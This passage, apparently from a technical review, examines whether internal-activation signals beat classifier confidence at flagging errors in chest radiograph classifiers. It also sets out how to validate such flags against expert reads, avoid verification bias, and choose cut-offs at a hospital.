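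Chapagai and colleagues cite one earlier attempt to combine map quality with confidence, in which Ademola and Bodhani reported marginal gains within a single dataset. They also cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians made worse diagnoses with help from a deliberately biased model. Showing them the model's explanations didn't undo the harm.

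## Whether internal signals beat the classifier's own confidence

Distances, error predictors and heat maps all take more work than reading the classifier's output, so they are worth using only if they find errors that the output misses. Since 2022, several groups have compared such internal signals with the classifier's confidence on the same images. In most of the comparisons on medical images, the internal signal did about as well as the classifier's confidence or worse.

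### Pneumonia radiographs, 2022

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores for detecting unreliable predictions on six medical image datasets. One held 26,684 chest radiographs labelled for pneumonia-like opacities. The others were breast ultrasound scans, retinal photographs and three sets of images only 28 pixels wide. Three of the scores use the network's internal activations. TrustScore is based on distances, and ConfidNet is a trained error predictor. DUQ replaces the softmax layer with distances to class centres, so it requires its own classifier.

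For the radiographs, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 70% of the images and tested it on 20%, or about 5,300. They set the threshold so that the model flagged opacities in 20% of the validation images that had none. They repeated the training from five random starts, which shows how much of a difference between scores is due to chance.

The softmax probability of the predicted class detected errors with an AUROC above 0.75 on all six collections. No other score, including ConfidNet, beat this baseline consistently across the collections, and TrustScore did significantly worse than it on the radiographs. Bernhardt and colleagues left out ConfidNet's second training phase, which put it at a slight disadvantage.

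TrustScore also did badly on images of kidney cells. When Bernhardt and colleagues plotted the feature vectors in two dimensions, the classes overlapped more in these two collections than in those where TrustScore did well. They judged the overlap by eye on six collections, but it fits the earlier example, where a distance fails to detect errors because they lie in the middle of the wrong class.

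They then repeated the comparison with a DenseNet-121 and a wider ResNet, and again no method beat the softmax baseline. They left out ConfidNet and DUQ because of the compute needed to train them, so ConfidNet's result on radiographs comes from only one architecture. All the pneumonia films came from a single collection, so the test doesn't show how the methods would perform at a new hospital.

### Photographs with and without shift, 2022

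Jaeger and colleagues asked the same question mostly on natural images, and added many kinds of distribution shift. They measured the AURC, the error rate among accepted decisions averaged over all cut-offs, where lower is better. (AURC values in this section are percentages.) Their benchmark includes a Mahalanobis distance, computed from the features of a vision transformer. On all six unshifted test sets it did worse than the same kind of transformer's softmax confidence. The results for small photographs in a hundred classes show where it did better:

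| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Corrupted (blur, noise and so on) | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New varieties of the known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Unknown classes, similar photographs | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| Unknown classes, another photograph collection | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| Unknown classes, house numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The distance beat the classifier's own confidence only on images of unknown classes, and not on all of them. Any prediction for such an image is wrong, so detecting unusual images is the same task as detecting errors. Jaeger and colleagues also removed the classifier's errors on images of known classes from these tests. The closest case in radiology is a hand radiograph given to a chest classifier, where distances were already known to work well.

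ConfidNet's results varied widely between datasets. It halved the AURC on microscope images of lymph node tissue, from 1.01 to 0.50, but more than doubled it on wildlife camera photographs, from 6.2 to 14.3. Testing it on only one of these datasets would have misled a developer about the other.

### Chest radiographs under shift, 2023

Bungert and colleagues applied this approach to medical images. They pooled X-rays from CheXpert, NIH and MIMIC, kept the classes common to all three, and trained a DenseNet-121. To simulate a new site, they held out either the NIH or the CheXpert X-rays from training. They also altered X-rays with brightness changes, motion blur, noise and elastic distortion.

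| Score | No shift | Corrupted films | New site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| Confidence output learned with the classes | 14.7 | 18.4 | 23.5 |
| Learned option to abstain | 19.4 | 26.5 | 32.8 |

ConfidNet beat softmax in all three columns, but by at most 0.3. Without shift, the difference of 0.2 means two fewer errors per 1,000 accepted decisions, averaged over cut-offs. Each value is the mean of three training runs, reported without an uncertainty interval, so differences this small may be due to chance. Monte Carlo dropout, which like softmax is a form of confidence, beat ConfidNet in every column.

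The change of site affected AURC far more than the choice of score did. It raised the softmax AURC by 7.8 points, and dropout recovered only 1.0 of those points and ConfidNet 0.3. Dropout was also inconsistent, helping on brightened films but hurting on darkened ones.

ConfidNet's small lead over softmax confidence on radiographs did not extend to other medical images. On fluorescence microscopy of cells from new batches, its AURC was 61.9, compared with 32.4 for softmax (lower is better). Bungert and colleagues conclude that no published method beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures.

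Dropout may lead partly because its decisions are more accurate, which also lowers the AURC. The network uses a softmax to assign each film to one of several classes, so the results don't distinguish missed findings from false positives, which a hospital would need to do.

### Distances tested against confidence, 2026

Bungert and colleagues didn't include a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score, and none of the three benchmarks tested an error predictor trained on several layers at once. Studies of medical images that do use such distances mostly test whether they detect foreign images rather than wrong predictions. *OpenMIBOOD* includes a Mahalanobis score from several layers for this task. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) reports that Mahalanobis distance consistently beat softmax scores at the same task, using features learned without labels.

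*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), the most thorough recent comparison of methods for detecting errors, compared softmax confidence with 19 other scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the error-detection AUROC for three networks, averaged over 77 shifted test sets. CANARY, the paper's own method, combines a distance with the softmax confidence.

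| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| TrustScore | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Every distance score used alone performed worse than softmax confidence, and for the ViT-B/16 the Mahalanobis score was worse than chance. To find out why, Shin and Kim varied one component of the distance at a time. Measuring it from the predicted class instead of from all training images raised the AUROC by 5.6 points when the distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence. The gain shrank because softmax confidence already mostly reflects how well an image fits its predicted class.

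CANARY therefore discards the 512 directions in which the training features vary most and measures the distance in the remaining ones. The reference images are correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and the score uses the 100th nearest. It converts the distance and the confidence to percentiles s_r and s_m among correctly classified validation images, with low values for suspicious predictions, and combines them as

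S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r.

The validation images also determine w, the weight on confidence, which ranged from 0.95 for networks with good confidence scores to 0.70 for the EfficientNet. The distance helped the EfficientNet most, but confidence still received most of the weight there.

CANARY's AUROC matched or beat that of softmax on 379 of 385 shifted test sets and was never more than 0.0002 lower. The average gains in the table are only 0.0008, 0.0045 and 0.0088. On DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, CANARY raised the AUROC from 0.8519 to 0.8538. However, 75 of the 77 test sets per network are artificially corrupted copies of the same photographs, and the gains were larger on naturally different images.

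The gains were also larger where softmax confidence was weaker. On ordinary images, softmax confidence detected errors with AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865 in two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. On shifted images, CANARY added 0.0008 for the first version and 0.0042 for the second. If this pattern holds, a chest classifier whose margin detects false positives with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69 should have a lot to gain.

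That extrapolation is doubtful. On smaller photographs in a hundred classes, two convolutional networks had softmax AUROCs of only about 0.79 under shift, yet CANARY added just 0.0044 and 0.0011. Their leftover features were weak predictors of error on their own, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57, compared with about 0.75 for transformer features. Confidence on radiographs may also be weak because the labels are noisy or the findings are faint, and measuring a distance fixes neither problem. Shin and Kim leave medical images to future work and acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error on an image that looks typical of the wrong class.

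### Why the final features have little left to give

The way a classifier learns its final layer gives a mathematical reason to expect small gains. For one finding, the layer computes p = σ(w·h + b) from the feature vector h. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where the sum runs over the training films and y is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not. Differentiating with respect to the weights and the constant, and setting the results to zero, gives

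Σ (y − p) h = 0 and Σ (y − p) = 0.

The residual y − p is the classifier's error. At the optimum, it is uncorrelated with each of the 1,024 features across the training films, so a linear regression of the residuals on the features would give coefficients of zero.

The same result follows without calculus. If a developer adds a linear correction a·h to the logit, the new logit is (w + a)·h + b, which has the same form as the old one. Training has already found the best weights for a logit of that form, so the best correction is a = 0.

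Mahalanobis distance has much the same limit. *ALIEN* (2025), a paper on language models, notes that the distance to the nearest class is very close to applying a linear layer to the features and then taking a soft minimum. If that layer resembles the classifier's own, the distance will mostly contain the same information as the logits.

Real training only approximates this optimum. Chapagai and colleagues gave positive examples extra weight, so the sum that vanishes is a weighted one. They also switched off a random half of the features at each step and kept the network from epoch 7 of 12, because it ranked validation films best. Finally, they penalised large weights. With an ordinary penalty of λ/2 times the squared weights, the condition becomes

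Σ (y − p) h = λw.

The residuals now correlate with the features, but only along w. A small correction along w multiplies w·h by a constant slightly above 1, so ranking the films by logit gives the same order.

### Where a signal could remain

The identity covers one layer, linear corrections and training films. It also sums over positive and negative calls together, which leaves room for a predictor trained on one kind of call. Take a made-up classifier with a single feature h and the logit h · ln 2, applied to 360 training films:

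| Feature h | Films | With the finding | Classifier's p | Call | Wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 90 | 16 | 1/9 | Negative | 16 |
| −1 | 90 | 12 | 1/3 | Negative | 12 |
| 1 | 90 | 78 | 2/3 | Positive | 12 |
| 3 | 90 | 74 | 8/9 | Positive | 16 |

The classifier's probabilities give expected counts of 10, 30, 60 and 80 films with the finding in the four groups. The residuals are +6, −18, +18 and −6, which add up to 0. Multiplied by h, they become −18, +18, +18 and −18, which also add up to 0, so no other linear logit fits these films better.

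Even so, the most confident negative calls are wrong more often than the borderline ones (16 against 12). The margin detects missed findings with an AUROC of 0.46, which is worse than chance. A linear predictor trained only on negative calls would reverse this ranking and reach an AUROC of 0.54. The group at −3 could be patients with an untreated pneumothorax whom the classifier calls negative because they have no chest drain.

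Such a pattern is less likely on a deep network's training films, because the network can also change its features to reduce the loss. On new films, the residuals need not vanish. A large network learns some noise from its training films, and a correction fitted on held-out films could remove part of it. At a new hospital, the relation between features and disease may also change, which would leave more to correct.

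Earlier layers might hold information that the final features have lost. Kale and Bajwa tested this in vision-language models by training a pneumothorax probe at every layer. In the models that detected some pneumothoraces, the probe worked best in late layers, and the information remained through the final layer. In Qwen2.5-VL, which answered "no" on every X-ray, the probe worked best at layer 1, and the information then faded towards the output.

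Probes on the classifier's activations did not beat the model's own margin when Kale and Bajwa chose the layer within the cross-validation, on films separate from those used for scoring. Their AUC was 0.578, compared with 0.586 for the margin. Because every positive film was an error, these AUCs measure how well each signal detects missed findings. The layer 1 probe had a higher AUC of 0.634, but that layer was the best of many, chosen on the same films used to measure its AUC.

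The image may also contain information that the activations don't. Halimi and colleagues grouped films by the shape of their frequency profiles and measured the classifier's AUROC in each group. AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and class proportions, sometimes nearly twice as much. However, the classifier's confidence might vary between the groups in the same way.

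An internal signal can differ from the classifier's confidence without helping to detect unreliable predictions. For positive calls, the heat-map measure that Chapagai and colleagues tested was almost unrelated to the margin, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.15, but it added nothing useful.

### A fair comparison

No published study on chest radiographs seems to have compared an error predictor that uses activations from several layers with a well-fitted confidence score at an unseen hospital. Such a comparison should use one frozen classifier with fixed thresholds, so that every score is tested on the same errors.

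The confidence baseline should be trained on the same labelled X-rays as the error predictor. Otherwise the comparison measures the value of the extra labels. In the CheXbreak experiments, a model trained on the classifier's output and a few clinical facts did far better than an untrained score, the output's distance from the decision threshold. An activation-based predictor that fell between the two would have beaten the untrained score despite being worse than the trained model.

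Confidence should also be an input to the error predictor, as it was in the two regressions that tested the heat-map measure. With activations in place of that measure, the developer fits these two models for each finding and kind of call:

s₀ = σ(f(m)) and s₁ = σ(f(m) + a·h).

Here f is a curve fitted to the margin m on the labelled films, and h denotes the activations. Comparing the activations alone with the margin alone can mislead, because a signal that performs worse than the margin may still help when combined with it, as CANARY's distances did, and one that performs better may be redundant.

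The comparison should include a third method, a copy of the classifier whose final layer the developer retrains on the same labelled films. A predictor that finds wrong negative calls is in effect detecting the disease, so whatever it learned could improve the classifier directly. If retraining prevents as many misses as the predictor catches, the predictor is useful only where the developer can't change the classifier.

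A developer has to make every choice, including the layer, regularisation strength and number of neighbours, without using the test films. Kale and Bajwa's 0.634 shows what happens when test data influence these choices. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trains error probes on language models, adds another check by leaving one type of error out of the training data and testing whether the probe still detects it. For radiographs, a developer could leave out the pneumothoraces without drains.

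The intervals should be paired, meaning that the analyst computes the AUROC of both models in each resample of patients and records the difference. Most of the chance variation affects both models alike, so it cancels. For the DenseNet-121's positive calls on NIH films, the 95% interval for the margin's AUROC runs from 0.632 to 0.662. The paired interval for the gain from the heat-map measure is about a fifth as wide, from −0.0011 to 0.0052. It rules out a gain of 0.01, which two separate intervals would have been too wide to detect.

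Finally, the test needs at least one hospital that contributed no films to either the classifier or the error predictor. The developer should report two results for that hospital, one with the weights from the training hospital and one after refitting both models on local films. At Stanford, the heat-map measure helped detect missed findings only after refitting. A hospital without labelled films could rely only on the result with the original weights.

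The set-up of Chapagai and colleagues already meets most of these conditions. Replacing the heat-map measure with the activations would take little extra computation, because the network produces the activations in the same run that gives the score. The main shortage is of confirmed misses, especially of pneumothorax.

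## Validating flags against expert reads

Testing a flag requires a list of the classifier's failures. That list comes from comparing its predictions with reference labels, so an error in either can put a prediction on the list. Suppose the classifier and the labels are each right on 95% of films and err independently. They then disagree on 9.5% of films, and the label is wrong in half of those cases. Labels accurate enough to train a classifier can therefore be too inaccurate to test a flag.

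### Labels taken from reports

Labels taken from radiology reports can be wrong either because the labeling software misread the report or because the report differs from what an expert sees on the film.

Misreading reports is the smaller problem, at least with newer software. Irvin and colleagues tested the program that labelled CheXpert on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. Its F1 score was 0.969 for detecting that a report mentions a finding, 0.952 for detecting that the report rules it out, and 0.848 for detecting uncertainty. The older method behind the NIH labels detected none of the reports that rule out an enlarged heart (an F1 score of 0), but the two programs were about equal on reports that rule out a pneumothorax (0.971 and 0.977).

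The gap between report and film is much larger. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, measured it on 650 films from Cambridge. Two radiologists labelled the films without seeing the reports, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists also labelled the reports without seeing the films, so the gap did not come from software errors. Across twelve findings, the films received 794 positive labels, of which 469 (59%) were negative in the reports. Of the 618 positive labels from the reports, 245 (40%) were negative on the films.

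If the reports were the reference standard, a classifier that agreed with the panel on every film would be counted wrong on 714 of 7,800 decisions. An earlier paper, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), also found disagreement between reports and image reads. Of 1,000 chest X-ray studies, 239 had a report labelled normal although radiologists had marked an abnormality on the image, and 194 had a report labelled abnormal although radiologists had marked none.

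Few of these disagreements are plain mistakes. A radiologist writing a report knows the patient's history and answers the referring doctor's question, so the report may mention a borderline heart as a precaution and leave out an old scar. Fytas and colleagues give the example that calling a shadow consolidation rather than an opacity often depends on knowing why the patient is ill. The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports described consolidation, but their labels from the reports agreed poorly with the labels from the films.

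The part of the report matters too. The CheXpert program reads only the Impression, the summary at the end. On 735 films from MIMIC-CXR, Fytas and colleagues labelled the Impression and the more detailed Findings section separately. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of labels that agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The correction is needed because most labels are negative. Two readers who each call a random 5% of films positive agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa is 0. Between the two sections of the same report, kappa averaged only 0.31 over four common findings. The Impression also agreed less well with the film than the Findings section did.

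The choice of reference labels can change which classifier looks best. For consolidation, the classifier that ranked first against the film labels ranked 13th against the report labels. Fytas and colleagues didn't test flags, but flags are probably more sensitive to this choice than classifier rankings are, because wrong labels make up a much larger share of a classifier's apparent failures than of all labels.

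They don't consider either kind of label better in general. But when the classifier sees only the image, labels read from the image are the fairer test of a flag, because otherwise the flag has to predict what a doctor knew about the patient.

### Single reads, panels and CT

Having one radiologist read each film removes the problems with reports, but it doesn't work for rare errors. In the hypothetical hospital with 10,000 films, the classifier makes 9,275 negative calls for pneumothorax, and 60 of them are wrong. If a radiologist reads those films, recognises 80% of the missed cases and mistakenly sees a pneumothorax on 2% of the rest, the radiologist will report 48 real misses and 184 false ones.

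A majority vote of three such readers would give 54 real misses and 11 false ones if the readers made their mistakes independently. In practice they tend to misread the same films, so the gain is smaller.

For very subtle findings, a majority vote can be less sensitive than a single reader. If each reader independently has a 40% chance of seeing a faint pneumothorax, a majority of three sees it 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. At least one of three readers sees it 78% of the time, but if only one does, the other two outvote that reader.

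Adjudication avoids the problem by having a senior reader reread the disputed films. At Cambridge, the senior radiologist mostly sided with the reader who had seen a finding. For atelectasis, the senior radiologist's labels agreed with a rule that counts a finding as present if either reader saw it with a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.21 for a rule that requires both readers to see it. An adjudicated reference can therefore contain many more findings than one based on a vote, and the same classifier will appear to miss more of them.

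For the CheXpert test set, one of the two best-known expert test sets, eight radiologists each read 500 studies from 500 patients. They rated every finding as present, likely, unlikely or absent, and Irvin and colleagues counted the first two as positive. The majority vote of five radiologists is the reference, and the other three are compared with the classifier. The classifier did better than all three on an enlarged heart, edema and effusion, but not better than their majority vote.

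In *VinDr-CXR*, three radiologists independently read each of the 3,000 test films. Two colleagues with more experience then reviewed the three reads and discussed them until they agreed on the final labels. None of the readers in either collection knew the patient's history.

A CT scan can settle some cases that a panel can't, because it clearly shows small pneumothoraces, including some that are invisible on the radiograph. A negative prediction is wrong in those invisible cases, but no flag based on the radiograph could be expected to catch the error. A study that uses CT as the reference should therefore also record whether experts can see the finding on the radiograph once they know it is there. Doctors order CT scans mostly for patients they are worried about, so the results may not hold for other patients. Follow-up, such as a second radiograph or a return visit, covers more patients,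 but a small pneumothorax may heal before then.

### A flag that finds label errors

Wrong labels add noise to a comparison between flags, and they can also favour the worse flag. Suppose the labelling software finds "the pneumothorax has resolved" in a report and labels the film positive. The lung has re-expanded, the drain is still in place, and the classifier correctly predicts no pneumothorax. Because of the wrong label, this prediction counts as a miss, and a flag that responds to chest drains gets credit for catching it.

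The table shows two made-up flags that each mark 100 of 1,000 negative calls. Flag B is the one that responds to drains.

| Negative calls | Number | Marked by flag A | Marked by flag B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real misses | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct calls with a wrong label | 30 | 3 | 24 |
| Other correct calls | 950 | 85 | 72 |
| "Failures" caught, by the labels | 50 | 15 (30%) | 28 (56%) |
| Real misses caught | 20 | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) |

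Flag B looks almost twice as good as flag A when judged by the labels, but it catches only a third as many real misses. It would be useful for cleaning a dataset but poor at protecting patients.

The opposite label error makes some failures look like correct decisions. If the radiologist and the classifier both missed a pneumothorax, the decision is scored as correct and a flag on it is scored as a false alarm. To check for both kinds of label error, a developer can have experts reread a sample of apparent failures and successes, both flagged and unflagged.

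### The steps of a validation study

1. Fix the classifier, its thresholds, the flag and the flag's cut-off, and write down the main comparison. If the developer changes any of these after seeing results, the study needs new films.
2. Choose films from routine work at a hospital that contributed none to training, and record the chance that each film had of being chosen.
3. Remove the classifier's output, the flag and the original report. Mix flagged and unflagged films in random order.
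4. Have at least three radiologists read every film independently.
5. Send the films on which they disagree to a senior radiologist, who also doesn't know the classifier's call.
6. Compare the classifier's calls with the result, separately for each finding and for positive and negative calls, and compute the intervals by resampling patients.

Blinding readers is easy to get wrong. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 films each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, recording whether they agreed with the dataset's label and correcting it if they didn't. Agreement was weak for pneumonia and pneumothorax. The true error rate could be higher still, because readers who see a label first may accept it in doubtful cases, just as they tend to accept wrong suggestions from software. Seeing the classifier's prediction would bias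 readers in a validation study the same way. Giving them only flagged films also undermines blinding, because readers who expect missed disease may look harder and find more of it.

The original report must be withheld from readers for a similar reason, although a study with a clinical question could give them the referral note. *VinDr-CXR* describes shuffling the films before assigning them to each reader, so that no two readers had the same order.

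Separating the results by finding and by kind of call produces 28 comparisons for fourteen findings. At the usual 5% level, one or two of them would look significant by chance even if the flag were useless. In step 1, the developer should name the one or two comparisons that matter most. Some collections also don't allow an analysis by patient. The VinDr-CXR test set has no patient identifiers, so Chapagai and colleagues had to treat each film as a separate patient.

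### When only flagged films get a second read

Rereading only the flagged films causes verification bias, a distortion that arises because the flag being tested affects whether a prediction is checked. Hospitals are tempted to do this because a radiologist will look at those films anyway.

In the 10,000-film example, the flag marks 952 of the 9,275 negative calls. If experts reread only these, they find 30 missed pneumothoraces but not the 30 others among the 8,323 unflagged negative calls. The flag then appears to catch all the misses when it catches half, and the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 240/270, or 89%, instead of 80%. Only the yield is still correct, at one miss in every 32 flagged films.

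The obvious remedy is to reread some unflagged films as well. But misses are so rare among them that a random sample of 500 is expected to contain only 1.8. Each film in the sample stands for 8,323/500 = 16.6 unflagged films, so each miss in it counts as 16.6 misses. The estimate of the flag's sensitivity then depends heavily on luck:

| Misses in the sample of 500 | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity of the flag |
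|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 64% |
| 2 | 28% | 47% |
| 3 | 17% | 38% |
| 4 | 7% | 31% |

The true sensitivity is 50%. In about one study in six, the sample contains no miss at all, and the flag looks perfect.

Leaving out the weights would be worse. With two misses in the sample, a plain count gives 30 of 32, or 94%.

### Choosing which films to read

Rereading all 952 flagged films and 500 others takes 1,452 reads. The developer can get a better answer from the same number of reads by distributing them differently. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the films into groups, or strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each sampled film by the size of its group divided by the number of films read from that group.

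Dividing the unflagged films by margin makes sense because missed findings tend to lie close to the threshold. Suppose the 1,500 unflagged negative calls with the smallest margins contain 20 of the 30 misses, and the other 6,823 contain 10. This is roughly the split we would expect if the margin detects misses with an AUROC of 0.83, as it does for the DenseNet-121 on NIH films.

The best number of films to read from a group is roughly proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the size of the group and p is the share of misses in it. This comes to 166 for the flagged films, 172 for the unflagged films with small margins and 261 for the rest. The table compares three ways to divide the reading. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated sensitivity over many repeated samples.

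| Choice of 1,452 films | Flagged | Unflagged, small margin | Unflagged, large margin | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged, 500 random others | 952 | 90 | 410 | 22 points |
| Random from all negative calls | 149 | 235 | 1,068 | 16 points |
| Best division | 403 | 417 | 632 | 12 points |

Of the three ways to divide the rereads, rereading every flagged film is the worst for estimating sensitivity, because it gives an exact count of the misses caught but leaves the number not caught almost unknown. With the best division, each reread film counts as 2.4 films if it was flagged, 3.6 if it was unflagged with a small margin, and 10.8 if it was unflagged with a large margin. The AUROC calculation must also weight each pair of a right and a wrong decision by the product of the two films' weights.

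The developer has to know roughly how common misses are in each group to find the best division, which takes a small pilot study or a cautious guess. An error of 12 points is also large, since a 95% interval would still run from about 26% to 74%.

The original reports can help reduce the typical error further. They are a poor reference standard, but they help locate misses. Suppose the reports mention a pneumothorax on 150 of the negative calls, and 44 of the 60 misses are among these, half of them flagged. Reading all 150 films and a random 1,302 of the rest reduces the typical error to about 8 points. The NHS trial of autonomous reading reviewed only the films on which the software and report disagreed. Those films would have worked well as one group in this design, alongside a sample of the films on which the two agreed.

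Reading 1,452 films three times each, at a minute per read, takes about 73 hours. Rereading all 9,275 negative calls would still yield only 60 misses, so a precise answer requires films from a longer period or several hospitals.

### Films that experts dispute

Experts often disagree about the same film, and a flag may be good at identifying those films. In *Confidence-Aware Severity Assessment of Lung Disease from Chest X-Rays*, Zandehshahvar, van Assen and colleagues (2024) had eight readers independently grade 1,208 films of 388 COVID-19 patients as normal, mild, moderate or severe, without any information about the patients. All eight agreed on only 18% of the films. Their grades spanned two neighbouring classes on 59% and three classes on 21%. On the other 2%, the grades ranged from normal to severe, mostly because of poor image quality.

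The reference was the median grade of five radiologists. Three other readers, a radiologist and two residents, served as a comparison for the model. This is fairer than comparing it with the five radiologists, whose own grades helped set the median. The model's grades had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the reference, compared with 0.78, 0.72 and 0.73 for the three readers.

The model also gave an uncertainty score, the entropy of its average output over 100 runs with dropout. This score measures confidence and doesn't use internal activations directly. It averaged 0.35 for normal films, 0.55 for mild, 0.64 for moderate and 0.36 for severe, and was higher on films where the readers disagreed more.

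Part of that pattern may come from the grading scale. A mild or moderate film has a neighbouring class on both sides, while a normal or severe film has only one neighbour, so both the readers and the model have more ways to be unsure about the middle classes. Comparing films within one class would show whether the score reflects reader disagreement beyond this effect. Zandehshahvar and colleagues suggest that readers could disregard the model's output when uncertainty is high, but that advice depends on how well the score separates the model's wrong grades from its right ones, which they don't report.

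A flag can score above chance by detecting only disagreement among readers. Suppose three radiologists check 1,000 positive calls by the classifier. They are unanimous on 800 films, where 80 calls are wrong, and split two to one on the other 200, where 100 calls are wrong. A flag that marks exactly the split films catches 100 of the 180 wrong calls (56%) and also marks 100 of the 820 correct ones (12%), so its AUROC is (1 + 0.56 − 0.12)/2 = 0.72. On the 800 unanimous films it marks nothing, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

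Such a flag is useful because it sends hard films to a second reader. But many of the "failures" it catches depend on who sat on the panel, and might have counted as correct calls with a different third radiologist. The flag also misses every case in which the classifier is plainly wrong on a clear film, as it might be if it had learned to look for chest drains. The margin helps least with these errors, and an internal signal is most needed for them. A developer should therefore report the AUROC twice, once for all films and once for films on which the experts agreed.

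This requires the individual reads, which most collections lack. The main exceptions are small or contain few serious findings:

| Collection | Size | Reads of each film | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert validation set | 200 studies | 3 | Majority |
| CheXpert test set | 500 studies | 8 | Majority of 5 |
| VinDr-CXR training set | 15,000 films | 3 | None; individual reads released |
| VinDr-CXR test set | 3,000 films | 3, then 2 reviewers | Consensus; individual reads not released |
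| Collab-CXR | 324 films | Up to 10, with and without AI | None used here |
| Cambridge films | 650 films | 2, then an adjudicator | Adjudicated |

Sun and colleagues used the Collab-CXR dataset to decide when software should defer to a radiologist. Its readers gave probabilities instead of a yes or no, which shows how unsure each one was. But different films had different combinations of readers, so a disagreement can reflect the readers as much as the film.

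For the CheXpert test set, researchers can also compare each X-ray with its report. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes a separate set of labels that a radiologist made from the reports without seeing the X-rays.

The VinDr-CXR training films are probably the best ones for studying disagreement among radiologists, as long as the classifier didn't train on them. Each read includes an anonymous code for the radiologist, so researchers can check whether a flag marks disputed films in general or only films read by an unusually strict radiologist.

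None of these collections is large enough to validate flags on missed pneumothoraces. The two CheXpert sets together have 16 cases on frontal films, the VinDr-CXR test set has 18, and the VinDr-CXR training set has 58 by majority vote. A classifier that missed one in five would miss about 18 in total, fewer than the 20 wrong decisions that Chapagai and colleagues required before computing an AUROC for a single finding.

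### A complete test on liver CT

A study from outside chest radiography comes closer to a full validation. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested six scores for detecting failures of software that a cancer centre in Texas was already using to outline the liver on CT scans. They took one scan per patient from routine work, set the cut-offs on 400 patients and tested them on another 400. A further 100 patients came from an external database covering 69 sites in seven countries.

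A failure was an outline that needed major editing, meaning changes on at least 10% of the slices that show the liver. Three readers rated every test scan on a five-point scale, flagged or not, which avoids verification bias. The majority decided whether an outline was a failure. There were 13 failures among the 400 internal test scans and five among the 100 external ones.

The software consists of five networks. The best score measures how closely their outlines of the liver agree, by counting the surface points that lie within 2 millimetres of each other. Like dropout, this confidence measure compares outputs rather than internal activations.

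| Score | Test scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between outlines | Internal | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Highest softmax probability | Internal | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Agreement between outlines | External | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Highest softmax probability | External | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

In counts, the best score flagged about 59 internal scans to catch the 13 failures, and about 27 external scans to catch the five.

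The published 95% interval for the score's sensitivity, 1.00 to 1.00, is too narrow. Bennett and colleagues computed it by resampling the scans, but the score caught all 13 failures, so no resample could include a missed one. An exact calculation gives an interval of 0.75 to 1.00 for 13 out of 13, and 0.48 to 1.00 for five out of five.

The number of failures also depended heavily on who judged them. One radiologist labelled the scans used to set the cut-offs and found failures in 13% of them. The same radiologist found about 40 failures (10%) in the internal test scans, where the majority found 13. The cut-offs were therefore tuned to a stricter standard than the one used to test them.

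The majority vote probably left only the obvious failures, which are easier to detect, and this may have helped the results. For the best score, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.64 on the scans used to set its cut-off, where a score normally does best, but 0.88 on the internal test scans.

Blinding was harder here than it would be for a chest X-ray classifier. The readers had to judge the software's outline, so they couldn't form an opinion before seeing it. Bennett and colleagues don't mention whether the readers could also see the detection scores. A radiologist can decide whether a film shows a pneumothorax without seeing the classifier's prediction or its detection score.

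Finding the 18 failures took 1,500 expert scores. Bennett and colleagues point out that a cut-off may stop working when the developer updates the model, and the hospital would then have to collect new failures to reset the cut-off.

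## Setting the threshold and running the flag at a hospital

A flag scores every classifier decision, and the hospital has to choose the score above which a radiologist looks at the film again. It can base this cut-off on the reading time it can spare or on the error rate it will tolerate among the decisions it accepts.

The 10,000-film example can show both. Its classifier makes 9,275 negative calls for pneumothorax, 60 of them wrong. Suppose that the hospital takes 250 films a day, so that 10,000 films are 40 days' work. Suppose also that the flag's scores follow a normal distribution for right and for wrong calls, with the same spread, and that the wrong calls score 1.28 standard deviations higher on average. A few possible cut-offs are:

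| Correct calls marked | Films marked per day | Misses caught, of 60 | Misses among unmarked negative calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 13 | 1 in 194 |
| 5% | 12 | 21 | 1 in 228 |
| 10% | 24 | 30 | 1 in 277 |
| 20% | 47 | 40 | 1 in 373 |
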